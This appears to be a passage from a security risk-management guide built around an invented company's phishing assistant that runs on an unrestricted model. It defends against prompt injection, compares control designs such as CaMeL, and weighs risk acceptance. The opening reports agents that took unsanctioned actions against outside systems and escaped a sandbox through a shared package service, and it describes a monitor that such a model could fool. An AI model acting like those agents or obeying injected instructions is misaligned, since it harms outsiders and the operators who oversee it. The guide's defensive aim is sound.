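AISI's results also suggest that the models' conduct mattered. Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, although AISI had turned off the classifiers and opened the internet connection for the whole evaluation. Most of the actions came from one long episode, so the counts are too small to rank the models. But they show that turning off classifiers didn't by itself make a model attack outsiders. Difficult tasks don't fully explain the behaviour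 either, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

The main objection is that the missing safeguards could have stopped the attacks, whatever caused them. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers that check Claude's autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them. The claim is plausible, though both developers have a commercial interest in showing that their products are safer than their test versions. But the operators could have restored or replaced these classifiers without making the model refuse anything.

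The choice of monitor also matters. One of Anthropic's newer monitors reads the model's reasoning after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor would have made the same mistake as the model, so their failures would have overlapped, as some barriers' misses do in the risk calculation.

A role for refusals is harder to rule out in OpenAI's case, because the company had deliberately reduced them. Full refusals might have made some agents stop when they reached an outside system. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same models with and without the reduction in the same environment. OpenAI mainly attributes the models' behaviour to impossible tasks, persistence and the agents' influence on one another, and their ability to carry it out to insufficient isolation.

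For the invented team, these incidents are most relevant to path F, in which the assistant gets stuck and uses credentials it was not meant to use. David and Gervais saw no such behavior in small, self-contained tasks, but agents in these incidents did this during long, difficult ones. The team should therefore keep path F in the threat model even if it returns to a model that refuses harmful requests. It should also reconsider the 2% estimate for the sandbox on path B. That estimate covers exploit code escaping or an analyst copying it out, but the team never considered a model trying to escape on its own.

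## Mitigations that do not depend on the model refusing

The invented team has chosen a model that doesn't refuse, so paths A to F need mitigations that still work if the model cooperates fully with the attacker. A cooperating model makes any tool call the attacker wants, and writes whatever the attacker wants to the people and programs that read its output.

David C describes the same worst case by supposing that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. The most important safeguards are then deterministic ones outside the model, such as a permission check. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for business customers, also requires controls that hold when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. It accepts advisory checks, such as having a second model review a plan, but never as the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

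Most mitigations pass this test only under certain conditions:

| Mitigation | Does it work with a cooperating model? | Paths it can cut |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower tool permissions | Yes, if the service behind the tool enforces them | A, D, E, F |
| Human approval | Yes, if the approver sees the real action and not the model's description of it | A, B, D, F |
| Isolation and outbound limits | Yes, except through the routes left open | B, D, F |
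| Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools | Yes against outsiders, but not against users | A, D |
| A separate classifier | Partly, because the model can reword its output | E |
| User verification | Yes | C; it also discourages B and E |
| Rate limits | Yes | None completely; they limit the damage from A and D |
| Logging with a response | Yes, if the model can't alter the logs | None at the first attempt; they shorten A, D, E and F |

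### Narrower permissions for tools

Path A works because the reset tool gives the new password to the assistant, which can mail it to anyone. The team changes the account service so that it sends new passwords only to the employee's registered phone. The attacker no longer receives the password, whatever the model does. Malicious emails can still trigger about 18 resets a year, each of which locks an employee out for a while.

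The team also restricts the mail tool to company addresses, which stops path D. A phishing assistant rarely needs to write to outsiders, so this rarely interferes with its work. For path E, the team limits the assistant's replies to employees to a few fixed messages, such as "This email is dangerous; do not open it." An employee who asks for a humiliating story about a colleague gets one of these messages instead. Analysts still receive free text, so an analyst could still get such a story.

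These changes follow the old security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs. OWASP (2025), a community that publishes software security guidance, lists ten main risks for AI agents, including hijacked behaviour, misused tools and abused privileges. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes its companion principle of "least agency", which gives an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also recommends minimum access for the shortest time needed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

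For path F, least agency means letting the assistant read only the ticket it is working on, so it can't find an analyst's login in an old ticket. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work only for a particular task and are stored outside the text the model reads.

Narrow permissions can still fail when permitted actions combine into something nobody authorised. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices pays to renew a subscription that is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. Permissions can also widen without a decision by the operator, for instance when an update lets a read-only connector change records. And if the limits block too much ordinary work, employees may turn to unsupervised tools.

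### Human approval of irreversible actions

An approval step pauses an action until a person accepts it. It suits actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data outside the company, but it can't undo earlier steps. OpenAI points out that if an agent has already read sensitive records, requiring approval for outgoing messages doesn't change that, and the records might leak by another permitted route.

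Suppose the team had left the reset tool unchanged and asked an analyst to approve or reject every reset that passed the permission check. If the company has ten legitimate resets a week, the analyst sees about 538 requests a year, of which 18 are malicious. At five minutes each, this takes about 45 hours. An analyst who misses 10% of the malicious requests reduces the expected loss on path A from $360,000 to $36,000. But only about one request in thirty is malicious, so the analyst may start approving requests out of habit. If half of the malicious ones get through, the expected loss is $180,000.

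*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Even a careful approver can miss data hidden in an email with invisible characters. In its example of an assistant that runs commands on a computer, users would have to approve many commands they don't understand.

A cooperating model can also mislead the approver. OWASP lists this risk as "human-agent trust exploitation". Auth0, which sells login software, describes it as using an agent's persuasiveness and human manner to manipulate people into unsafe actions. If the assistant writes "routine reset for a locked-out employee" and the analyst approves the request on that basis, the analyst is relying on the model again. The approval screen should therefore take its information from the tool call and show the account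 affected, the effect of the action and where any data will go. Asking for approval less often also helps, because each request then gets more attention.

### Isolation and limits on outbound traffic

Isolation limits what a program can reach, and outbound limits restrict where it can send data. The safest outbound limit is an allow-list, which blocks every destination the operator has not approved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-authored, recommends separating high-risk agents from other systems and denying them write access to logs.

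Restricting an agent's access to outside resources reduces its usefulness more when its task depends on them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a sandbox does not make an agent that analyses a company database any less useful, although the agent's answers can still leak data. Restricting a coding agent to trusted sources makes it significantly less useful if it needs outside documentation and software.

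In the invented company, the unrestricted model and the exploit code on path B can both stay in the sandbox, which has no internet access. The weak point is where files leave the sandbox, so the team disables copying to analysts' laptops and requires a second analyst to approve the release of any file. This slows legitimate work, and a determined analyst could still retype a short program. But path B mainly involves careless mistakes, and these steps make them much harder to make.

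Isolation also fails through services that the operator considers part of the safe environment. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a shared package service that could reach the internet. The invented team should list every service its sandbox can contact and ask what a skilled attacker inside the sandbox could do with each one.

### Keeping strangers' text away from powerful tools

Outbound limits contain an attack after the model has read a hidden instruction. The team can also design the system so that the model has no powerful tools with which to carry out the instruction.

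Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent's actions should require approval from a person or validation by another reliable check.

The invented assistant originally had all three. Meta describes a similar email assistant that can satisfy the rule by reading only trusted senders, losing access to private data, or sending mail only to trusted recipients or after human review. A phishing tool has to read untrusted mail, so the team's restriction on recipients is the natural choice. Password resets also change a sensitive system, so they need their own restriction or approval. Meta says the rule isn't a complete defence and doesn't cover the agent's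 mistakes or the help it gives attackers. It therefore does little against paths B, E and F.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are stricter. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that achieve this at least partly by giving up some of the agent's freedom:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
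|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Choose a listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no; a later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer for the attacker's own document |
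| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools; a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text, and its answers go into variables that the privileged model can't read | Falsify the content of those variables |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's original request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, before the system removes the request |

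Map-reduce suits the first stage of the invented assistant's work. A quarantined model reads one reported email and answers "dangerous", "safe" or "unsure". Ordinary code then opens a ticket or starts the sandbox. Even if the quarantined model completely obeys the hidden instructions on paths A and D, it has no tools to call.

The attacker can still persuade the model to call a dangerous email safe. The team could send analysts a sample of the "safe" emails, or have ordinary code run every attachment in the sandbox regardless of the model's answer. The ticket also no longer includes the model's written explanation, which analysts may want. If the team keeps the explanation, it has to treat the text as untrusted and keep it away from any model with powerful tools.

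Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue from ten worked examples but don't measure how often attacks succeed against these designs. Researchers have measured this for one of the designs, CaMeL.

### How CaMeL works and what it costs

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a "code, then execute" design by Debenedetti and colleagues. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it adds labels that control where data may go. It works in four steps:

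1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted data. It writes a short program for the task.
2. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check these labels against the operator's rules.

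An injected instruction can change a value in the program, such as a name or a date, but it can't add a new step. If the program that handles a reported email contains no directory lookup, an attacker can't make it perform one.

The rules in the last step still matter. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a program takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its "untrusted" label, but the rule checks only that the subject and body are trusted, so it allows the program to send the message. This rule makes sense if the user wants to reply to a stranger, but for path D the team would need one that rejects untrusted addresses.

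*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which a supervising agent assigns tasks to others. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while no attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL. The researchers note that this may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark.

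In every remaining successful attack, one agent correctly treated a piece of text as untrusted, then included it in its request to another agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that, under mild assumptions, it can happen in any hierarchy of separately protected agents with a source of untrusted data. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately. No attack succeeded against it in 949 attempts on each model, though by the rule of three, the true success rate for each model could still be as high as about 0.3%.

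The protection makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner had to write its program before seeing the data, and sometimes the data showed that the task needed another step. The invented team's open-weight model may be weaker than the best models tested, so the team should measure this loss on its own tasks.

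The loss is larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, since the planner can't know in advance what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write many alternative branches. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still choose which branch the agent took by putting misleading content on the screen. Rules about data offer little help here, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

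For the invented assistant, CaMeL would block paths A and D. It would probably block much of path F too, because an agent that can't add steps can't decide to use a login it finds along the way. But CaMeL treats the planning model and the user as trusted. If an employee asks for something harmful, a planner without refusals will write a program to do it. Paths B and E therefore need other mitigations.

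### Classifiers, user verification and rate limits

A separate classifier doesn't depend on the main model's refusals, so it can replace some of the protection that the team lost with its hosted model. The protection is only partial because a model that cooperates with an attacker can keep rewording its output until the classifier accepts it. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Classifiers can also fail on mixed content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a topic filter that judges a whole message at once and may accept it because part of it is on topic.

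The team also has to choose what to block. A classifier for malicious code would block the malware analysis that the team changed models to do, as the old refusals did. A classifier for sexual or abusive text about real people would interfere much less, and it would cover requests from analysts, the part of path E that the fixed replies don't cover.

User verification confirms who is making a request. The team can restrict requests for exploit code to named analysts and record each request under the analyst's name. This discourages misuse, but it doesn't stop a verified analyst from being careless or malicious. A second login factor on the ticket system, such as a code from a phone, would also cut path C, which no control on the model can affect. Verification doesn't help with paths A and D, because the employee who reports the phishing email is a genuine user and the person who wrote the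 hidden instruction never logs in.

Rate limits restrict how often an action can happen, regardless of the model's output. On the original path A, a limit of five resets a day would hardly affect the expected 18 hijackings a year if they were spread out. But if an attacker sent 600 emails in one morning, the limit would reduce the expected number of hijacked accounts from 54 to at most five. The limit would also delay legitimate resets during a real mass phishing attack, when 40 employees may need new passwords at once, so the team should let a person raise it.

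### Logging with someone to respond

Logging an attack reduces harm only if somebody notices the record and acts in time. On path A, the first account could be lost within minutes, so logging mainly protects later victims.

The team's permission check also helps detect attacks. With the replacement model, it rejects about 162 unjustified resets a year, or roughly three a week. Each rejection suggests that someone planted an instruction and the model obeyed it. An analyst who investigates can block the sender and search for similar emails before one gets through.

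The services behind the tools should write these records, since a cooperating model could leave things out of its own account. OpenAI recommends recording who started the task, which agent acted, what it tried to do, where any data went and what changed. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to find. The invented company's logs would also contain employees' private mail, so the team has to limit who can read them.

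Whoever responds needs to be able to both stop an agent and cancel its credentials. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may leave its credentials valid elsewhere, while cancelling them may not stop work already under way. The team should practise doing both. Infosecurity Magazine reports the NCSC's advice that an agent is not ready for deployment if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

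### Sending only some work to the unrestricted model

The hypothetical team replaced its hosted model for every task, even though refusals had mainly interfered with malware analysis. It could instead route malware analysis to the unrestricted model and keep using the hosted model for everything else.

Cisco Talos, a security research group, suggests a gateway that detects refusals and sends the refused requests to a smaller, unrestricted model. Analysts always get an answer, and the organisation can keep using a leading model for most work. Talos acknowledges that running two systems is a burden and that it is difficult to make both interpret a request the same way.

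More seriously for this threat model, the gateway would send the unrestricted replacement exactly the requests that the hosted model had refused as harmful. On path A, the hosted model complies with 5% of requests. If the gateway passes on the other 95% and the replacement complies with 90% of those, the overall compliance rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90, or 90.5%, which is slightly worse than using the replacement alone.

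Routing requests by task is safer, with ordinary code choosing the model before any model reads the content. Requests that a logged-in analyst makes in the malware tool go to the unrestricted model, which runs in the sandbox without access to mail, the staff directory or password resets. Reported emails go to the hosted model, and any it refuses go to an analyst.

With the original tools, this routing would return path A's expected loss to $20,000 and leave path B's at $95,000. The total for paths A, B and C would fall from $470,000 to $130,000. However, the reduction on path A depends on the hosted model's refusals and resistance to injection, so it fails the test at the start of this section. The team should therefore keep the narrower permissions as well. Removing powerful tools from the unrestricted model is the part of routing that does pass.

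The unrestricted model will still read hostile material, and a malware sample can contain instructions aimed at the model analysing it. If the hosted model later reads the analysis as a trusted request, those instructions can gain trust they should not have, a problem called boundary laundering. The analysis should preferably go only to a person. If it does go back to the hosted model, the model should receive it as untrusted data.

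### Trusted access in exchange for other controls

Trusted-access programmes offer vetted customers another way to get fewer refusals. For security work, these include OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that Daybreak now has two tiers. Partners in the higher tier get a more advanced cybersecurity model that is less likely to refuse higher-risk tasks.

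*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains the reasoning behind this kind of exchange. Anyone who asks a model about a software flaw can claim to be a defender, but an institution's confirmation of that claim is harder to fake.

In Wybitul's proposal, classifiers sort the model's answers by risk. Everyday content needs no verification, while advanced cybersecurity content needs confirmation from the user's institution. The system still refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone, and it logs verified users' work for later audits. The supplier replaces some refusals with identity checks and monitoring. Wybitul acknowledges that the system would reduce privacy, give less access to people without a suitable institution, and sometimes misclassify answers. The proposal is conceptual and provides no evidence of how much misuse the system would prevent.

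Before the invented team joined a programme, it would need the terms in writing, because each one affects the threat model:

- Which refusals and classifiers does the supplier relax, and which requests stay blocked?
- Does the change apply to the whole account or only to named users and tasks?
- What identity checks do the company and its analysts have to pass?
- How long does the supplier keep prompts and outputs, and who can read them?
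- What could lead the supplier to suspend access, and how much warning would it give?

If the change applied to the whole account, reported emails would also go to the less restricted model, and the risk from path A could increase. A separate account for malware analysis would avoid this. The data terms matter because the team's prompts contain employees' mail and may contain stolen passwords.

### Whether vetting by the supplier is enough

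Many defenders resent having to ask a supplier for permission. Cisco Talos calls the burden of refusals a "safety penalty". Each refusal sends an analyst back to manual work, perhaps during an attack, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. Vetting by the supplier may add another delay, especially for a team that applies for access only after an intrusion has begun. A supplier can also change its policy or model without warning. Talos wants organisations to have a fallback model and control their own safeguards, and advises them to start by measuring how often their current model refuses.

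The refusal rates that Campbell and colleagues found for malware analysis support the complaint, although the models they tested dated from 2024. But Talos overstates its main example by describing GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used, as unconstrained. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests.

Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that being admitted by a vendor does not make a business ready to use cyber AI, and that the business needs its own guardrails. OpenAI divides responsibility in a similar way. The customer decides who may use an agent, what data it can reach and which actions need approval, even when a supplier runs the whole agent platform.

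Both sides want safeguards, though Talos wants them on the condition that the organisation controls them. They disagree about how much the supplier's vetting adds. It may add a lot where a user could take the model's output elsewhere, as on path B, because the supplier can turn away unknown customers and monitor the ones it knows. It adds almost nothing on path A, because the supplier would have verified the invented company but would know nothing about the stranger who wrote the phishing email, and an unmodified reset tool would still give that stranger the password.

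## Deciding which remaining risks to accept

Mitigations cost money and slow people down, so the invented team won't adopt every one. For each path, it has to decide how to respond to the risk. NIST's glossary describes a risk response as an "intentional and informed decision". By that standard, the team hadn't accepted the risk it was running when it installed the new model and kept the old threat model, because nobody had chosen to take that risk.

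### The possible responses

NIST names five responses:

| Response | What it means | Example for the invented team |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Remove the exposure | Return to the hosted model and its safeguards, or give up the change before it goes live |
| Mitigate | Add or strengthen a control | Have an analyst approve password resets |
| Transfer | Move the cost or responsibility to another party | Insure against hijacked accounts |
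| Share | Move part of it | Hire a firm to run the sandbox, under a contract that makes it pay part of any damage |
| Accept | Carry on with the risk as it is | Leave path C, the stolen login, as it was |

Once a change is live, teams easily forget that avoiding the risk is an option, because they treat the new model as given. Insurance pays the company after an attack, but it doesn't make the attack less likely, and people outside the company may receive nothing.

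Accepting a risk is usually the last step. FedVTE, a US government training service, notes that acceptance typically doesn't reduce a risk, and that an organisation may first lower the risk by other means and then accept what remains. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which myctrl.tools reproduces, allows acceptance with "appropriate justification or rationale". *Respond Step (Risk Responding)*, The Art of Service's summary of other NIST guidance, lists four grounds for choosing a response: cost, effectiveness, acceptability and feasibility. Because acceptability is listed separately from cost, a low-cost response can still be unacceptable.

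### Comparing costs with savings

The team first estimates the cost and effect of two mitigations, each applied alone to the original tools. On path A, analysts would approve every password reset. This would cost $30,000 a year and lower the probability that a malicious reset gets through from 0.10 to 0.005. On path B, a stricter network block would cut the sandbox off from the company's other systems, including the shared clipboard. This would cost $90,000 a year and lower the probability that exploit code escapes from 0.02 to 0.004.

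| Mitigation | Yearly cost | Yearly loss without it | Yearly loss with it | Saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: approval of resets | $30,000 | $360,000 | $18,000 | $342,000 | $312,000 |
| B: network block, company's own losses | $90,000 | $95,000 | $19,000 | $76,000 | −$14,000 |
| B: network block, outsiders' losses included | $90,000 | $285,000 | $57,000 | $228,000 | $138,000 |

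The team should mitigate path A and accept the remaining $18,000, which is slightly less than the path cost with the hosted model. This decision can hold even if the team's estimates are far off. If tired analysts approved half the malicious resets, the approval step would still save $180,000. If the permission check were much better than the team thinks and let through only 2%, the approval step would save about $68,000.

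Counting only the company's own losses, the team should accept path B, but by a narrow margin. The block would pay for itself if an escape cost $592,000 instead of $500,000, or if the code escaped 2.4% of the time instead of 2%, and nobody knows either figure that precisely. If the estimated saving has the same factor-of-five error that the team assumed for its yearly losses, the block has roughly a 43% chance of saving more than it costs.

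The order in which the team considers mitigations also matters. If the account service already sends new passwords only to employees' registered phones, requiring approval would prevent almost no further loss on path A. The team should therefore price the cheapest effective change first, then recalculate the remaining risk before considering the next. Paths D and F have no dollar estimates, but the team shouldn't treat their risk as zero. Restricting the mail tool to company addresses and the assistant to its current ticket costs so little that the team can justify both without an estimate.

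These comparisons assume the team keeps the new model, so the team also has to consider avoiding the added risk by going back to the hosted model. With the approval step, the new model costs $158,000 a year on paths A to C, including the $30,000 for approvals. The hosted model cost $55,000. The new model therefore has to provide at least $103,000 a year worth of malware analysis that the hosted model would have refused. If nobody can show that it does, the team should go back. The team could instead send only the malware work to the new model, but that would leave expected losses of $130,000 plus the cost of running two models.

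### Harm to people outside the company

Exploit code that leaves the sandbox may damage other organisations more than the company that produced it. Suppose each escape costs outsiders $1 million and the company $500,000. The block then saves $228,000 a year for $90,000, which reverses the decision on path B. Any loss to outsiders above about $92,000 per escape would also reverse it.

NIST's definition supports counting these losses, because it covers risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the organisation making the decision. Many companies would still leave them out because someone else pays for them.

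Who may accept a risk is a separate question from how much harm it could do. A company that accepts a risk only to itself bears any loss and gets the benefit. But if the leaked code later damages a hospital network, the network's owners bear a loss they never agreed to risk, and they get no benefit from faster malware analysis. Still, getting consent from everyone who might be affected would be impractical. Companies put strangers at small risk whenever they send out a delivery van, and society mostly handles this with safety rules and liability for damage.

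A more workable standard is that the change shouldn't leave outsiders worse off. With the hosted model, path B cost outsiders an average of $40,000 a year. The new model raises that to $190,000, and the block lowers it to $38,000. By this standard, the team should buy the block even if it costs them more than it saves them. The standard isn't perfect, because it assumes the old level of risk was fair to outsiders.

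The team also has an interest in the answer, because its own analysts wanted the less restricted model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses a similar problem at model providers. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers have to assign four separate responsibilities: owning a risk, overseeing it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. The code doesn't bind the invented company, but separating these responsibilities would help there too. Someone who gains nothing from the new model should check the estimate of how much it could harm other people.

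### Averages and rare, very large losses

Losing $95,000 every year and losing $95 million once in a thousand years have the same expected yearly loss. A company can budget for the smaller loss, but the larger one could bankrupt it, and the company won't last long enough for its losses to average out.

Path B could have a smaller version of this problem. The team's $500,000 is an average, so some escapes could cost far more. Suppose 19 out of 20 escapes cost $100,000 each because somebody notices quickly, and the other costs $8.1 million. With the new model, the company would have about a 9% chance of an $8.1 million loss within ten years. The block would reduce that to about 2%. The block would still cost $14,000 a year more than it saves on average, but a company that couldn't survive the large loss might sensibly pay that.

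Past records are unlikely to show such a pattern. If the company had seen five escapes, there would be a 77% chance that none was the expensive kind. If none was, the recorded average would be $100,000 per escape, a fifth of the true figure. At the estimated rate, five escapes would take about 26 years. The team should therefore ask separately how bad a single escape could be and whether the company could survive it.

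Insurance suits rare, very large losses better than frequent small ones, as long as the policy covers damage caused by the company's own AI system. But outsiders can also suffer such a loss, and the company's ability to survive it doesn't help them.

### The argument that attackers have such models anyway

People who want to accept these risks often say that removing refusals here changes little, because attackers can already get an unrestricted model elsewhere. The argument needs each of these premises:

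1. Attackers can get a model that doesn't refuse.
2. That model is about as useful for the harm in question as the company's.
3. Someone whom the company's model turned away would go and use the other one.
4. The harm needs nothing else from the company, such as its data, its permissions or its employees' trust.
5. Only the added risk matters when the company decides.

10a Labs counted thousands of such models, so their availability is hard to dispute. The invented team downloaded its model from a public source, so attackers can use the same one. That wouldn't be true of a more capable model that a supplier reserves for vetted customers.

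Whether people will switch to another model is less certain. A determined criminal will download one, but an employee acting on a spiteful impulse may give up after one refusal, so a small obstacle can prevent harm from less committed people.

The argument fails completely on path A. An attacker can use an unrestricted model at home to write a better phishing email, but only the company's assistant can reset a password inside the company. Public availability makes path A worse, because an attacker can practise on a private copy of the model and send only the hidden instructions that worked. The argument also fails on path D, where the attacker needs the staff directory, which another model can't reach. Path F has no outside attacker who could use another model, and the harm comes from credentials in the company's own tickets. Path C doesn't involve the model.

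On path B, the argument has some merit. A stranger who finds the leaked exploit code could perhaps have produced it with the same public model, so the leak might add little to the harm that outsiders would have suffered anyway. But the leaked code saves its finder that work, and it may exploit a flaw that the company's analysts discovered and few others know about. The block would become a bad purchase again only if more than 91% of the $1 million in outside damage would have happened without the leak. The argument doesn't apply to the company's own loss of $500,000.

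The argument that the same harm is possible with other tools is strongest for Path E. An employee can get a humiliating story about a colleague from many other models, and the story needs little from the company except the colleague's name. That may reduce the added harm, but the employer is still responsible when the employee writes the story with a tool it supplied.

For general misuse, the argument can be a good reason to give refusals little weight, but not to ignore attack paths through the company's own accounts and tools.

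### OpenAI's test of a model without refusals

OpenAI faced a larger version of this decision in August 2025, when it was about to publish gpt-oss, an open-weight model it could never recall. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm partly from how often the released version refused requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers can alter a model after downloading it, so before release they assumed that gpt-oss's refusals would be gone.

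OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Playing that attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, while keeping its general abilities intact. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the results with three other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

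Removing refusals mattered in biology. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the human experts. The altered model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

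On the hacking tests, removing refusals added nothing because the original model hadn't refused any of the tasks. The special training didn't clearly improve its score on professional-level puzzles either. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. They thought an attacker might manage that many in a private sandbox, but that the repetition would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

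These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that it might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. They didn't give the competing open-weight models the same special training, so they probably underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's tests provide some outside evidence.

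The 2025 study's hacking result is now out of date. OpenAI's closed models have since broken into Hugging Face, and open-weight models have improved too. Moonshot AI published the parameters of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. In a joint evaluation by the UK's AISI and the US government's CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The 2025 study used different tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but nobody can now assume that an open-weight model without refusals is too weak at hacking to matter.

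The method is now more useful than the result. A team that wants to rely on the availability argument can compare its own model, with refusals removed, to the models attackers already have, but it has to repeat the test because those models keep changing.

Wallace and colleagues also point out the weakness of considering only added risk. Each new open-weight model may be only slightly more capable than the last, so each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little risk. After enough releases, the public has access to a very dangerous model, even though no single release seems to have caused this. They recommend considering absolute risk as well. The same reasoning applies to companies that each install an unrestricted model because others already have.

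### Where the law rules out acceptance

A company can't accept some risks just because preventing the harm would cost more than the expected loss. The EU's ban on "nudification" applications, for example, has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

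The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act. The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The rules differ for providers, who put a system on the market or into service, and deployers, who use one.

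A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks it if both of these are true:

- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or functions, and getting it takes no significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

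A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Lawful use of a system with poor safeguards doesn't break it, and neither does producing such material by accident.

The regulation's preamble mentions refusal training as one possible safeguard, alongside output controls, content filters, restrictions on use and detection of abuse, but the regulation doesn't specifically require refusals. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company may therefore accept the remaining risk only after it has put adequate safeguards in place.

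Before the rules were final, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, argued that providers and deployers with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable when third parties misuse a system that doesn't explicitly facilitate such deepfakes. The final rules partly reflect this position, but providers must still account for foreseeable ways around their safeguards and take reasonable corrective action when misuse is discovered.

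Suppose the invented company operates in the EU. The sexual story on path E probably falls outside the ban, because the assistant produces only text and the preamble explains realism in terms of a person's face, voice or body. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027 and may clarify what "similar material" means. However, the Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

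The answer would change if the team gave the assistant a tool for making or editing pictures. Under the AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a company that built its own assistant would probably count as a provider as well as a deployer. The assistant's purpose would still be to examine phishing mail, but sexual images of colleagues could be a foreseeable result of pairing an image tool with a model that refuses nothing. The employee wouldn't need to modify the system, because somebody removed the refusals before the company installed the model. The company would then have to add adequate safeguards or leave out the image tool. The availability of other nudification tools would be no defence, since the ban applies to each system separately.

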